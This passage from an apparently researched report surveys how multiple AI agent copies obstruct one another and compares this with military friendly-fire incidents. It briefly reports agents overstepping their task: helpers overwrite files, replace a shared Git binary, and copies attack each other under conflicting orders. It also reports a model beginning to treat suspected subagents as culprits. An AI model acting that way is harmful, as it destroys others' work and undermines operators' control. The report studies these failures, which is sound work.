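Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down. In 42 per cent of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other didn't take this into account. Sharing information is therefore not always enough, since a copy can receive an update and still act on outdated information. In another 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26 per cent, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed.

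A team can also do worse than one agent even when its members don't obstruct each other, because dividing the work adds overhead. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, on matched computing budgets. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents could research news, official filings and operations. Teams whose members didn't communicate did 70.0 per cent worse at planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft. Teams with a coordinator did badly there too, although no agent overwrote another's work. One agent looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could see, and a third did the only necessary step.

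The agents in CooperBench also spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. But raising the 100-step limit didn't improve their results, so a shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Avoiding collisions by working apart

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now old, and newer models handle shared code differently. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on swarms of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents in each swarm ran the same model and shared a forum and a code repository, but each had its own virtual machine. Some swarms were told to form teams, some received a list of roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and the games were all bad.

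Anthropic tracked the fraction of pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that the swarm merged into the main version. It also tracked code sharing, the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents had written. An agent that wrote 80 lines of a 100-line file scores 0.2 on that file, and files the agent wrote more of count more toward its overall score.

Swarms of the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the fraction they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both left most unfinished. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of what they proposed, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with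 relatively high code sharing.

Keeping work separate isn't a fault in itself, and the pre-assigned teams did roughly the same. But a high merge rate shows only that the pieces didn't conflict, and neither measure captures whether they fit together, as a game's pieces must. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, saw similar avoidance in its own trials. It made writes fail if the shared state had changed since the agent last read it, which is the standard protection against lost updates. Without a hierarchy, the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor later said that this protection reduced overhead but didn't end the confusion.

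Some jobs are hard to divide. When Anthropic had parallel copies of Claude build a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form computers can run, each copy could at first take a different failing test. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was one giant task, and every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. According to InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, worked around this by having each copy compile part of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler.

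### How common obstruction is in use

Researchers have also looked for overwriting in products people already use. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, letting a main agent start helpers whenever it chose. Annotators read all 1,062 run records and found 804 coordination problems in 650 of them. The largest group, a third of the problems, involved shared files and environments. Uncoordinated writes alone made up 213 problems, so they affected at most about one run in five.

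In one Codex run, the main agent had written and built a program when a helper replaced two of the program's files with a differently organised version. The main agent noticed and had to reconcile the two versions. The program then passed its test, so not every such problem counts as a failure. In a Claude Code run, two helpers both kept test files in a folder called /tmp/t1. One deleted and recreated the folder, and the other kept working with the wrong files without knowing it.

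Using helpers was sometimes worth this trouble. Helpers raised Claude Code's success rate on the longest tasks from 7.1 to 21.4 per cent, but lowered it on short bug fixes from 83 to 59 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute many of the problems to other causes, such as launching so many helpers that time ran out.

Agents' pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub often overlap in time. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in 2,807 projects. In 40.2 per cent of the projects, at least two were open at once, and 99.5 per cent of these overlapping pairs came from the same product. The researchers tried merging one pair from each of several hundred projects, and 19.8 per cent of the same-product pairs conflicted. For about a quarter of the files affected across all the conflicts, one side had edited the file and the other had deleted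 it.

The agents in these pairs weren't necessarily copies of one model, since a product can change its model between requests. Nobody recorded what each agent knew or what its instructions were, so the conflicts can't be sorted by cause. No work had been lost yet, because the merging software reports such a conflict before it overwrites anything.

Pairs from different products conflicted more often, in 41.7 per cent of cases, but this may not mean that copies of one model conflict less. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) also reports rates for the 60 projects that had usable pairs of both kinds. These were 28.3 per cent for same-product pairs and 43.3 per cent for different-product pairs, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078).

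### Why attacks are missing from these results

None of these studies reports one copy attacking another, but in most of them the copies had little opportunity to do so. The agents in Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams could claim tasks, edit files, run tests and mark tasks as complete, none of which stops another agent. In CooperBench and the game-building swarms, each agent had its own environment. These results show that copies with a shared goal obstruct each other, but not how the same copies would behave if they could shut each other down.

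The commercial tools are a better test, because their helpers often shared an environment. One helper replaced the shared copy of Git, the program that tracks changes to code, so later commands in that run used the altered version. This still counts as obstruction, not attack. Li and colleagues derived 28 kinds of problem from the records, and none is an attack, which is some evidence that attacks were rare. But all the helpers in a run worked for one main agent, so they had less reason to mistake each other for intruders.

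Copies attacked each other in Anthropic's program-rewriting experiment, but their orders conflicted. Testing whether stale views alone can lead to attacks would require copies with compatible orders, out-of-date information and the power to disable one another. None of the studies above combined all three.

*Relic* (2026) describes an incident, reported by the AI company Prime Intellect, that may show an intermediate step. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes in shared code, suspected that subagents were interfering, and gave its research advisors read-only instructions. This response was mild and quite possibly sensible, but the model had begun to deal with the suspected culprits as well as the code. It was reacting to an unexplained edit, which is also all that a lost update leaves behind.

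## Identical choices that collide

Copies can also get in each other's way because they see the same thing. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents running the same model at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository. Programmers use separate branches to keep their changes apart, which doesn't work if they choose the same name.

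The same thing happened on open-ended tasks. Several agents in several runs of a fiction workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, with each agent on its own project, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

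Crowding does the most damage when agents all choose the same scarce resource. In Anthropic's run with the overloaded job queue, only about one request in 20,500 succeeded. Constant requests might have helped a single agent, but they give no agent an advantage when all of them do it.

Sharing information would not have led the agents to choose different branch names, because they already knew much the same things. Each lacked a fact that set it apart from the others. The randomness in how models choose words doesn't help much either. If each copy picks one particular name with probability 0.6, two copies will match at least 36 per cent of the time.

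### Why identical processes cannot elect a leader

Computer scientists study this problem as leader election, in which exactly one member of a group must declare itself the leader and the rest must declare that they are not. *AgentsNet* (2025), a set of coordination tests for language models, counts a group as successful only if exactly one agent answers yes when asked whether it is the leader. A group that can elect a leader can settle most collisions, since the leader can assign the names or the time slots.

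Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, proved that identical deterministic processes in a ring cannot be sure of electing one. Deterministic means that a process's current state and the messages it receives completely fix its next step. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell the argument with a ring of four processors, and Aspnes, in *Leader election*, gives the general proof:

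1. All four start in the same state, so each processor matches the one opposite.
2. If opposite processors match in one round, and their neighbours match too, they receive the same messages and move to the same new state. They therefore match in the next round, and in every later one.
3. When one processor declares itself leader, the processor opposite does the same. The ring gets two leaders or none.

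Telling the processors that there are four of them doesn't help. The proof assumes that they run in step, so a group whose members start at different times may get a leader by luck. Even then, no deterministic program can guarantee one.

One solution is to give every processor a different number. Each sends its number clockwise and passes on only numbers larger than its own. The processor that gets its own number back must have the largest and becomes the leader.

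The other way to break the tie is randomness. In a method from Itai and Rodeh, each of the *a* remaining contenders volunteers with probability 1/*a*. A lone volunteer wins. If several volunteer, only they go on to the next round, and if nobody does, the contenders repeat the round. With two contenders, exactly one volunteers half the time, so the election takes two rounds on average. Even in a very large ring, the average is only about 2.44 rounds. But Aspnes points out that the election can't be guaranteed to finish by any deadline, because the contenders may keep making the same random choices.

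### Random backoff between two senders

Ethernet, the standard way of wiring computers together in a building, relied on this kind of randomness from the start. In *Ethernet*, Metcalfe and Boggs (1976) described the original design, which connected many stations to one cable with no central controller. A station held back while it detected another transmitting. If two started at almost the same moment, their signals garbled each other, and both stations detected this and stopped. They would have collided again if both had retried immediately, so each waited for a random time first, and the average wait grew as collisions became more frequent.

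The later standard doubles the range of waiting times after every collision. Take two senders that have just collided:

- Each waits either 0 or 1 time slots, chosen at random. They pick the same slot with probability 1/2. Otherwise the earlier one transmits, and the other hears it and holds back.
- If they collide again, each picks from four slots, and the chance of a third collision is 1/4.
- After that they pick from eight slots, and the chance is 1/8.

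All three retries fail with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. The doubling would be useless without the random choice, since both senders would wait 1 slot, then 2, then 4, and collide every time.

Metcalfe and Boggs also noticed that waiting can cause a collision. When a long transmission ends, all the waiting stations detect the silence at the same moment and "pile on together". Copies that watch the same log for a signal that a file is free could collide in the same way. Another weakness was that a station could take more than its share by not slowing down. The low-level software in each station prohibited this. A similar limit, enforced by the job queue, would have stopped agents' programs from making requests 30 times a second.

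### Whether a model can supply the randomness

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and the methods they use instead can make collisions worse. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put agents in groups of four. Each agent decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the fraction taking part and one third. If each of the four agents independently takes part with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056.

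Each prompt also contained an identifier, a random 32-digit number unrelated to the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still used it, behaving roughly as if they took part whenever it fell in the lowest third of its range. This worked well when each agent had a different identifier, with losses between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four agents had the same identifier, 91 per cent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 per cent of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20 per cent for independent choices. Their losses were 0.21 and 0.19, higher than the 0.11 lost by a group in which nobody ever takes part.

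Giving the copies different labels doesn't always prevent collisions either. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own identifier, of a common kind that begins with the time of its creation. The identifiers all came from the same millisecond, so they shared their leading digits and all fell in the lowest third of possible values. Over 90 per cent of the agents took part. When the identifiers were 1, 2, 3 and 4, the GPT-6 Sol agents took part in 92, 2, 100 and 34 per cent of groups respectively. The numbers made the agents behave differently, but without a rule for using them, the overall share taking part was not one third.

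Telling the agents to choose at random, independently of the others, helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61 per cent of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69 per cent of Gemini groups were still unanimous. Giving each agent a private random number from an outside source worked far better. In all 768 answers, the agents took part exactly when their number was below 1/3. If the operator had instead assigned fixed roles, naming one agent in each group to take part, the loss would have been 0.007, an eighth of the loss from independent draws. Fixed roles also did better than random choice in the repair example, by 2.0 to 0.83.

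These agents made a single decision and had no history to learn from, whereas those in *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) could see their own collisions. In each round, every agent in a ring of 3, 5 or 11 chose one of two colours and tried to differ from its neighbours. If all the agents have the same colour and all switch, they match again, and this can repeat indefinitely. GPT-4.1 Nano stayed stuck. OpenAI's o3, which could keep private notes between rounds, thought of waiting a turn before switching, and in a smaller trial GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the lowest number switch while the others stayed. The weaker o3-mini failed on its own but escaped in two of three trials when the researchers put o3's notes in its prompt. A weaker model may therefore be able to follow a tie-breaking rule that it could not invent. A simple program that updated its colour with probability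 0.3 came closer to the best colouring than o3 on all three rings.

### A shared goal and a die

In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (November 2026), Wang tested whether agents would use randomness if they were offered it without being told its purpose. The agents sat at 81 points of a triangular lattice whose edges wrap round, so each had six neighbours. Each held one of three roles, and every neighbour with the same role counted as a conflict. The prompt gave each agent the team's goal of having no conflicts, its own role and its neighbours' roles. Every decision was a fresh query, with no memory, messages or name.

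The prompt also mentioned an optional tool that would draw one of the three roles at random, using weights the agent chose.

Rolling a die helps here because agents that always take their best option get stuck. Suppose an agent shares its role with one neighbour, while two neighbours hold the second role and three hold the third. The agent has one conflict if it stays and two or three if it switches, so it stays and the conflict remains. An agent has to accept an extra conflict for a while before the lattice can reach a better arrangement.

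| Model | Times an agent left such a position on a weighted roll | Conflicts left, first starting arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 364 of 1,373 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 2,124 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 2,564 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 of 2,425 | 22 |

The lattice began with 92 conflicts. Claude Opus 5.5 removed them all by round 22, and by round 34 from a second starting arrangement. The other models were still stuck at round 40. In tests on single agents, Claude's average weights were 0.74 for staying, 0.26 for the role with one extra conflict and 0.003 for the worst role. Claude never rolled the die when it had no conflict, so the finished arrangement did not change. Without the die, no model left a stuck position.

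When Wang asked for reasons, Claude said in all ten replies in which it left that the neighbour with the same role sees the same situation, so nothing changes if both stay. That correctly describes the leader-election problem, but not quite the problem on the lattice, where neighbours never moved at the same time. The roll worked there because it got agents out of a dead end.

In Wang's second test, agents did move simultaneously. Twelve of them travelled round a three-lane track, six in each direction, and two that tried to enter the same cell both stayed where they were. On average, about three of the twelve GPT-6.2 Astra agents were blocked each round without a die, and fewer than 1.5 with one. Without the die, a blocked agent whose situation hadn't changed gave a different answer only about one time in twenty. Claude's answers already varied about half the time, and its agents formed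 one-way lanes without the die. Adding the die only delayed this, from round 49 to round 72 in one pair of runs and from 62 to 76 in the other. Each condition was a single run, so the exact delays mean little, but it makes sense that extra randomness would slow a group that already has enough.

### Guessing a number together

Agents can also diverge by settling into roles. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether prompts encourage this. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the sum had to equal a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many they were or what the others guessed. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

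The prompt told every agent to guess the midpoint of the remaining range, which is the best strategy for one player but a poor one for ten. Suppose ten agents' guesses must sum to 84. If all of them guess 8, the sum is 80, and if all guess 9, it is 90. Six need to guess 8 and four need to guess 9, but the agents can all alternate between 8 and 9 indefinitely. Identical agents that search in this fixed way generally succeed only if the target is divisible by the size of the group.

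Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions: the plain prompt, the same prompt with a different persona for each agent (a quantum engineer in Berlin, for example), and personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess. With personas, the agents developed more stable differences in how high they guessed. With the added instruction, those differences also complemented each other better, by Riedl's statistical measures. But the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions.

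Results for other models were mixed, with 100 groups per condition. Personas raised success from 51 to 71 per cent for Qwen3 and from 60 to 75 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding the instruction to consider others lowered these rates to 58 and 71 per cent. The small Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 11 per cent with the plain prompt and 5.5 per cent with the full one. Thinking about the others doesn't reliably help, perhaps because an agent that cannot see them has so little information to use.

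A Qwen3 agent would learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high, note that guesses must be whole numbers, and reread the instructions. The feedback would be contradictory for a lone player, but here it only meant that other agents had changed their guesses between rounds. Some agents suspected this, but they couldn't tell which others had changed their guesses or by how much, and they kept repeating the same reasoning. Riedl made the runs more reliable by adding a line that told agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once. A copy in the shop could also fail to account for the other copies and conclude that the connection limit doesn't matter, when another copy keeps changing it back.

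### What it costs to make copies different

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends reducing sameness in a group of agents by varying their models, training, prompts and reasoning methods, mainly because similar models share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence. It acknowledges that this may make each agent somewhat less consistent or efficient.

The loss of predictability matters a lot for copies that have to work together. An operator who tests one copy learns something about all of them, but ten agents with different prompts each have their own habits, and any of the 45 pairs might clash. Differently trained models can also fail at tasks that require everyone to act alike, as the simulated drivers did when some had learned American rules and others Indian ones.

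Mixing models may not make their choices much more varied. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models the same identifiers, the models made the same choice in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, against 53 per cent expected by chance. The researchers didn't test mixed groups, but agreement that strong suggests such groups would often collide too.

Personas require fewer resources, and in Riedl's experiments, which personas a group had made no detectable difference, so a plain label might work as well as a detailed biography. Some labels risk dividing agents into factions. In a leader-election game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents received the name of a model family, not always their own. They talked of a "Qwen coalition" and a "GPT front" and campaigned for votes along those lines. Numbers seem safer because they give agents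 a way to differ without suggesting sides.

The best compromise is probably to give each copy a different number, tell all of them what the number is for, and keep the copies otherwise identical. Agent 7 could start its branch names with 7 and send its requests in the seventh second of each minute. An operator can then predict what every copy will do, and no two do the same thing. Random choice is a weaker substitute when there are many copies and few options: if 30 copies each pick one of 100 names at random, the chance that at least two match is 99 per cent. It is still useful where nobody can assign numbers in advance, provided ordinary software draws separately for each copy and records the result so that the operator can reconstruct what happened. Numbering also fails if an operator restarts agent 7 while the old session is still running, because both agents then have the same number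 and will choose the same branch.

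## Friendly fire: how people mistake their own side for the enemy

Two copies that pick the same file name only interfere with each other's work, but a copy that mistakes another for an intruder may try to shut it down. Armies have the longest record of this kind of mistake. They call it friendly fire, or fratricide, when forces trying to hit an enemy attack their own side instead. Inquiries into these attacks often reconstruct what each person knew and when, so they are good evidence of how people with the same goal but different information come to attack each other.

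### How common friendly fire is

For years, friendly fire was usually thought to cause about 2 per cent of casualties. The military historian Charles Shrader estimated a similar share in *Amicicide* (1982), a large collection of cases. In the Gulf War of 1991, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. A committee of Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, to investigate. Its report, *Who Goes There* (1993), argued that the Gulf figure looked unusually high partly because the earlier estimate was far too low.

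Collections of anecdotes miss many cases, because shooters often don't know whom they hit and have reasons to keep quiet if they do. In November 1758 two British detachments in Pennsylvania, one of them under George Washington, fired on each other in fog at dusk. Between 13 and 40 men died. Washington left the circumstances out of the next day's reports and didn't write about them for almost 30 years. Physical evidence can show what the participants missed. American warships off Guadalcanal carried shells with coloured dye so that each crew could recognise its own splashes. After one night battle, the crew of the American cruiser Atlanta found 19 hits marked with green dye, the colour used by another American cruiser, San Francisco.

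The Office of Technology Assessment put more trust in casualty surveys, in which doctors had recorded wounds in detail and worked out which weapons caused them.

| Survey | Deaths from friendly fire | Share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13 of 99 (13%) | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 60 of 392 (15%) | 12% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 51 of 500 autopsies (10%) | 11% |
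| Gulf War, 1991 | 35 of 148 (24%) | 17% |

The Vietnam figures cover only four kinds of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands, so they probably miss some cases. The report concludes that 15 to 20 per cent may be normal, which is a little more than the surveys support. "More than 10 per cent" fits them better. The earlier surveys also cover mostly jungle fighting, where friendly troops are hard to see, but high rates occurred elsewhere too. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025) quotes a Canadian study that attributed 7 to 21 per cent of Allied casualties to friendly artillery alone in Operation Veritable, a 1945 offensive in north-west Europe.

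The friendly-fire share of deaths also depends on how much damage the enemy does. If the enemy had killed 1,000 Americans in the Gulf instead of 113, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3.4 per cent of the total. Some analysts prefer to compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy losses, which in that war were 20,000 or more. For AI copies, a more useful figure might be the fraction of agents shut down as hostile that were in fact friendly. Where copies far outnumber intruders, that fraction could be high even if each copy seldom makes a mistake.

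### Identification, position and coordination

Sometimes friendly fire happens simply because people fail to recognise their own side. In May 1941, British torpedo planes hunting the German battleship Bismarck attacked the British cruiser HMS Sheffield, though the two ships looked nothing alike. The torpedoes missed, and one pilot radioed an apology.

In other cases the attackers know who is on their side but not where each side is. On 25 July 1944 more than 1,500 American heavy bombers set out to attack German positions near St Lô in Normandy. Dust from the first bombs hid the targets, so later crews aimed at the dust, which the wind was blowing towards the American lines. Bombs that fell short killed 111 Americans that day.

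Coordination can fail even when both forces are trying to prevent an accident. In August 1944, American troops in Normandy marked their positions with yellow smoke, while the Royal Air Force used yellow smoke to mark its targets. The troops' efforts to identify themselves therefore drew more bombing from British aircraft.

The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces an American army count of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam in which soldiers fired directly at a target. Poor coordination was the main cause in 45 per cent, misidentification in 26 per cent and inexperience in 19 per cent. The rest had no known cause.

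At the army's training centre in California, troops fight mock battles with guns that fire lasers and sensors that record every hit. A study of 83 of these battles found 18 cases of friendly fire. In half of them, the shooter could have avoided the mistake just by knowing where a neighbouring unit was. In another third, the shooter needed to know the position of a single stray vehicle. In the remaining sixth, the friendly vehicle was so close to the enemy that only an identification device would have helped. Early results from a training ground in Germany suggested instead that misidentification mattered more than disorientation, perhaps because nearby hills made it easy to keep one's bearings.

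These percentages are less reliable than they look, because most incidents have several causes and fixing any one of them might have been enough. In one computer simulation, friendly fire disappeared when forces had either perfect knowledge of each other's positions or perfect identification devices. There can therefore be more than one change that would have ended a conflict, and the practical question is which is easiest to make. According to Syms (2008), the British defence ministry lists three options: better awareness of the situation, identification devices, and training.

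### Barking Creek, 1939

On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, observers reported unidentified aircraft high over the Essex coast, but there was no raid. A controller at North Weald airfield sent up Hurricane fighters to intercept the reported aircraft. Two reserve pilots took off after the main group and followed at a distance, and the others didn't know they were there.

According to a common explanation, a radar station then made the confusion worse because its equipment could not reliably distinguish aircraft in front of it from aircraft behind it. The Hurricanes climbing over England appeared on its screen as more Germans approaching from the sea. Controllers sent up more fighters to meet them, and those fighters were misread in the same way.

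The new arrivals included Spitfires from Hornchurch. Their pilots believed a raid was under way, had never been in combat, and had no reliable way to identify friendly aircraft in the air. Two aircraft trailing behind a formation looked to them like enemy fighters escorting bombers. The flight's leader, Adolph Malan, ordered an attack, and said later that he had called it off when he recognised the aircraft. The two pilots who attacked said they had not heard him call it off. They shot down both reserve Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots, Montague Hulton-Harrop. A court martial acquitted both attackers.

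No German aircraft took part. The defenders produced the evidence of an attack themselves by reacting to a false report. Copies could do the same if their repairs triggered alarms that brought in more copies.

### The Black Hawks, 1994

After the Gulf War, American fighters patrolled a zone in northern Iraq that Iraqi aircraft were forbidden to enter. Army helicopters carried officials to meetings in the same zone. On 14 April 1994 two F-15 fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters there, and all 26 people aboard died. The sequence was roughly this:

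1. The Black Hawks entered the zone and reported this to an AWACS, a large radar plane with a crew of 19. The controller for flights outside the zone took the call, and nobody handed the helicopters over to the controller for flights inside it.
2. The helicopter crews kept the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside the zone. They didn't know that the air force expected a different code inside.
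3. The F-15s arrived. Under the written rules, no friendly aircraft would enter before fighters had searched the zone, so the pilots believed they were first. In practice, the helicopters often went in earlier.
4. The lead pilot reported a radar contact. The AWACS replied that it saw nothing there, and after a second report it confirmed that it had radar returns. Nobody mentioned the Black Hawks.
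5. The F-15s' electronic queries brought no reply to one code and only a momentary friendly reply to another.
6. The lead pilot flew past at high speed and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on short wings, which made them look more like Hinds. The second pilot flew past too and made a radio call that the leader took as agreement. The second pilot said later that it wasn't meant as a positive identification.
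7. Both pilots fired, about eight minutes after the first radar report.

People on the AWACS had the information that would have stopped the attack and were in radio contact with the fighters, but the information never reached the pilots. Scott Snook, an army officer whom an American jet had wounded in Grenada in 1983, examined why in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and argued that nobody had behaved very strangely. Several members of the AWACS crew shared the duty of watching the helicopters, so each could assume that somebody else was doing it.

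Snook's broader explanation is practical drift, in which what people do gradually departs from what the written procedures require. Planners write rules for the worst case, when every group depends closely on every other. On ordinary days the groups hardly affect each other, and the rules get in the way. Each group therefore finds its own shortcuts, which work, and newcomers learn them as the normal way to do the job. When the groups suddenly do depend on each other, each follows its own local practice but expects the others to be following the written rules.

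Snook's theory fits the Black Hawk case very well, as expected, because he built it on that case. It's harder to use for prediction, because many organisations drift without an accident, and outsiders learn of the drift only when something goes wrong. But the theory does explain how the pilots could be both confident and mistaken. They knew the rule about who entered first, but had no way to know that the helicopter crews had stopped following it.

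### The Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot is an American system that detects aircraft and missiles with radar, classifies them with software and shoots them down with its own missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots killed three friendly airmen in two incidents.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a radar-homing missile, apparently aimed at the battery. The crew queried it electronically and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard. British investigators found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad. They also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew. Other units were tracking friendly aircraft, but the battery's crew had only limited access to that information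 because their own communications equipment had not yet arrived.

A day later, an American F-16 pilot made the opposite mistake. After a warning that a hostile missile system had locked on to the aircraft, the pilot fired at the source, which was a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. By then commanders had ordered crews to keep launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire by itself. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a ballistic missile that didn't exist appeared on the screens, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer meant this as preparation, but the battery was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

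In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It found that operators had learned to trust the software of a largely automatic system. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in this war nine enemy missiles threatened areas that Patriots defended, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board also found that the identification system performed poorly, as exercises had shown before the war, and that the batteries received too little information from the wider network. It recommended giving operators more control over what the system did.

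Because friendly flights far outnumber missiles, even very accurate software can raise many false alarms. Suppose it recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it raises 9 correct alarms and 41 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms are false. Even if it mistakes only one flight in 10,000, nearly a third are false. An operator who thinks the software is 99.9 per cent accurate will trust its alarms far too much. The same would be true of a program that looks for intruders on a system full of friendly copies.

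### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for a group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at navy ships there. On the night of 21 to 22 December, the cruiser fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets that were returning to the carrier. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

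The trouble started well before that night. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that day's air strikes on Yemen. Its identification equipment kept failing, as did Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on watch didn't know the identification system wasn't working, so they took the lack of friendly replies as stronger evidence than it was.

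Air Force Times (2025) describes how the ship's crew then lost track of friendly aircraft. Link 16 was down from about six in the evening until just after nine. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, who called superiors to object. Later, as the jets returned, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and they labelled two that were still in the air "unknown". The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, as TWZ reports, and the group's radar plane was having radar problems.

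The captain's team believed that every friendly aircraft was on deck, so when the first jet flew towards the ships, they identified it as an anti-ship missile. The jet's crew saw the ship launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them.

The carrier group's legal officer noticed a friendly track where the supposed missile had been, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes later, according to the investigation.

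Investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and the navy removed the captain from command. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a crew that didn't challenge its captain forcefully enough, and a lack of cohesion in the group. This summary doesn't mention the equipment, although a navy officer told reporters that the identification fault also affected other ships. The navy has since spent over $55 million to correct the combat software.

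### Losses in the 2026 Iran war

Abraham (2026), *Iran war*, counts four American jets lost to apparent friendly fire in the war with Iran by early December 2026. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es on the night of 1 to 2 March (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*, U.S. Central Command, 2026), while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members survived.

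The fourth loss was an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report Central Command's preliminary assessment that another American aircraft mistakenly targeted the jet after Iran launched several drones and missiles. The pilot survived. Iran's Revolutionary Guards say the Americans hit the jet deliberately, but Pavithran (2026), in *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident*, notes that Tehran has published no evidence for this. The Pentagon has replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", which describes only the last step in a chain of events like the one that led to the Gettysburg's mistake.

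These official accounts don't include what the shooters knew, so they can't show whether position, coordination or identification failed first. They do fit a pattern in which friendly fire is more likely when real threats are in the same sky, as they were in both 2026 incidents. In 1991, by contrast, the Americans lost no aircraft to friendly fire. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this to control of the air so complete that they could adopt very restrictive rules about shooting.

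### Experiments on shooting and trust

Accident reports cover only cases that ended in an accident, so they can't show how often the same conditions cause no harm. Researchers have tried to isolate some of the causes in the laboratory.

*Errors in the Heat of Battle* (Wilson, Salas and colleagues, 2007), a review of earlier research, traces friendly fire to breakdowns in shared cognition, the common understanding that lets team members anticipate one another. It groups these breakdowns into communication, coordination and cooperation, and for each it lists behaviour that an observer could look for, such as whether people passed on information. The lists are useful for examining an incident, but the review doesn't measure how much each kind of breakdown contributes.

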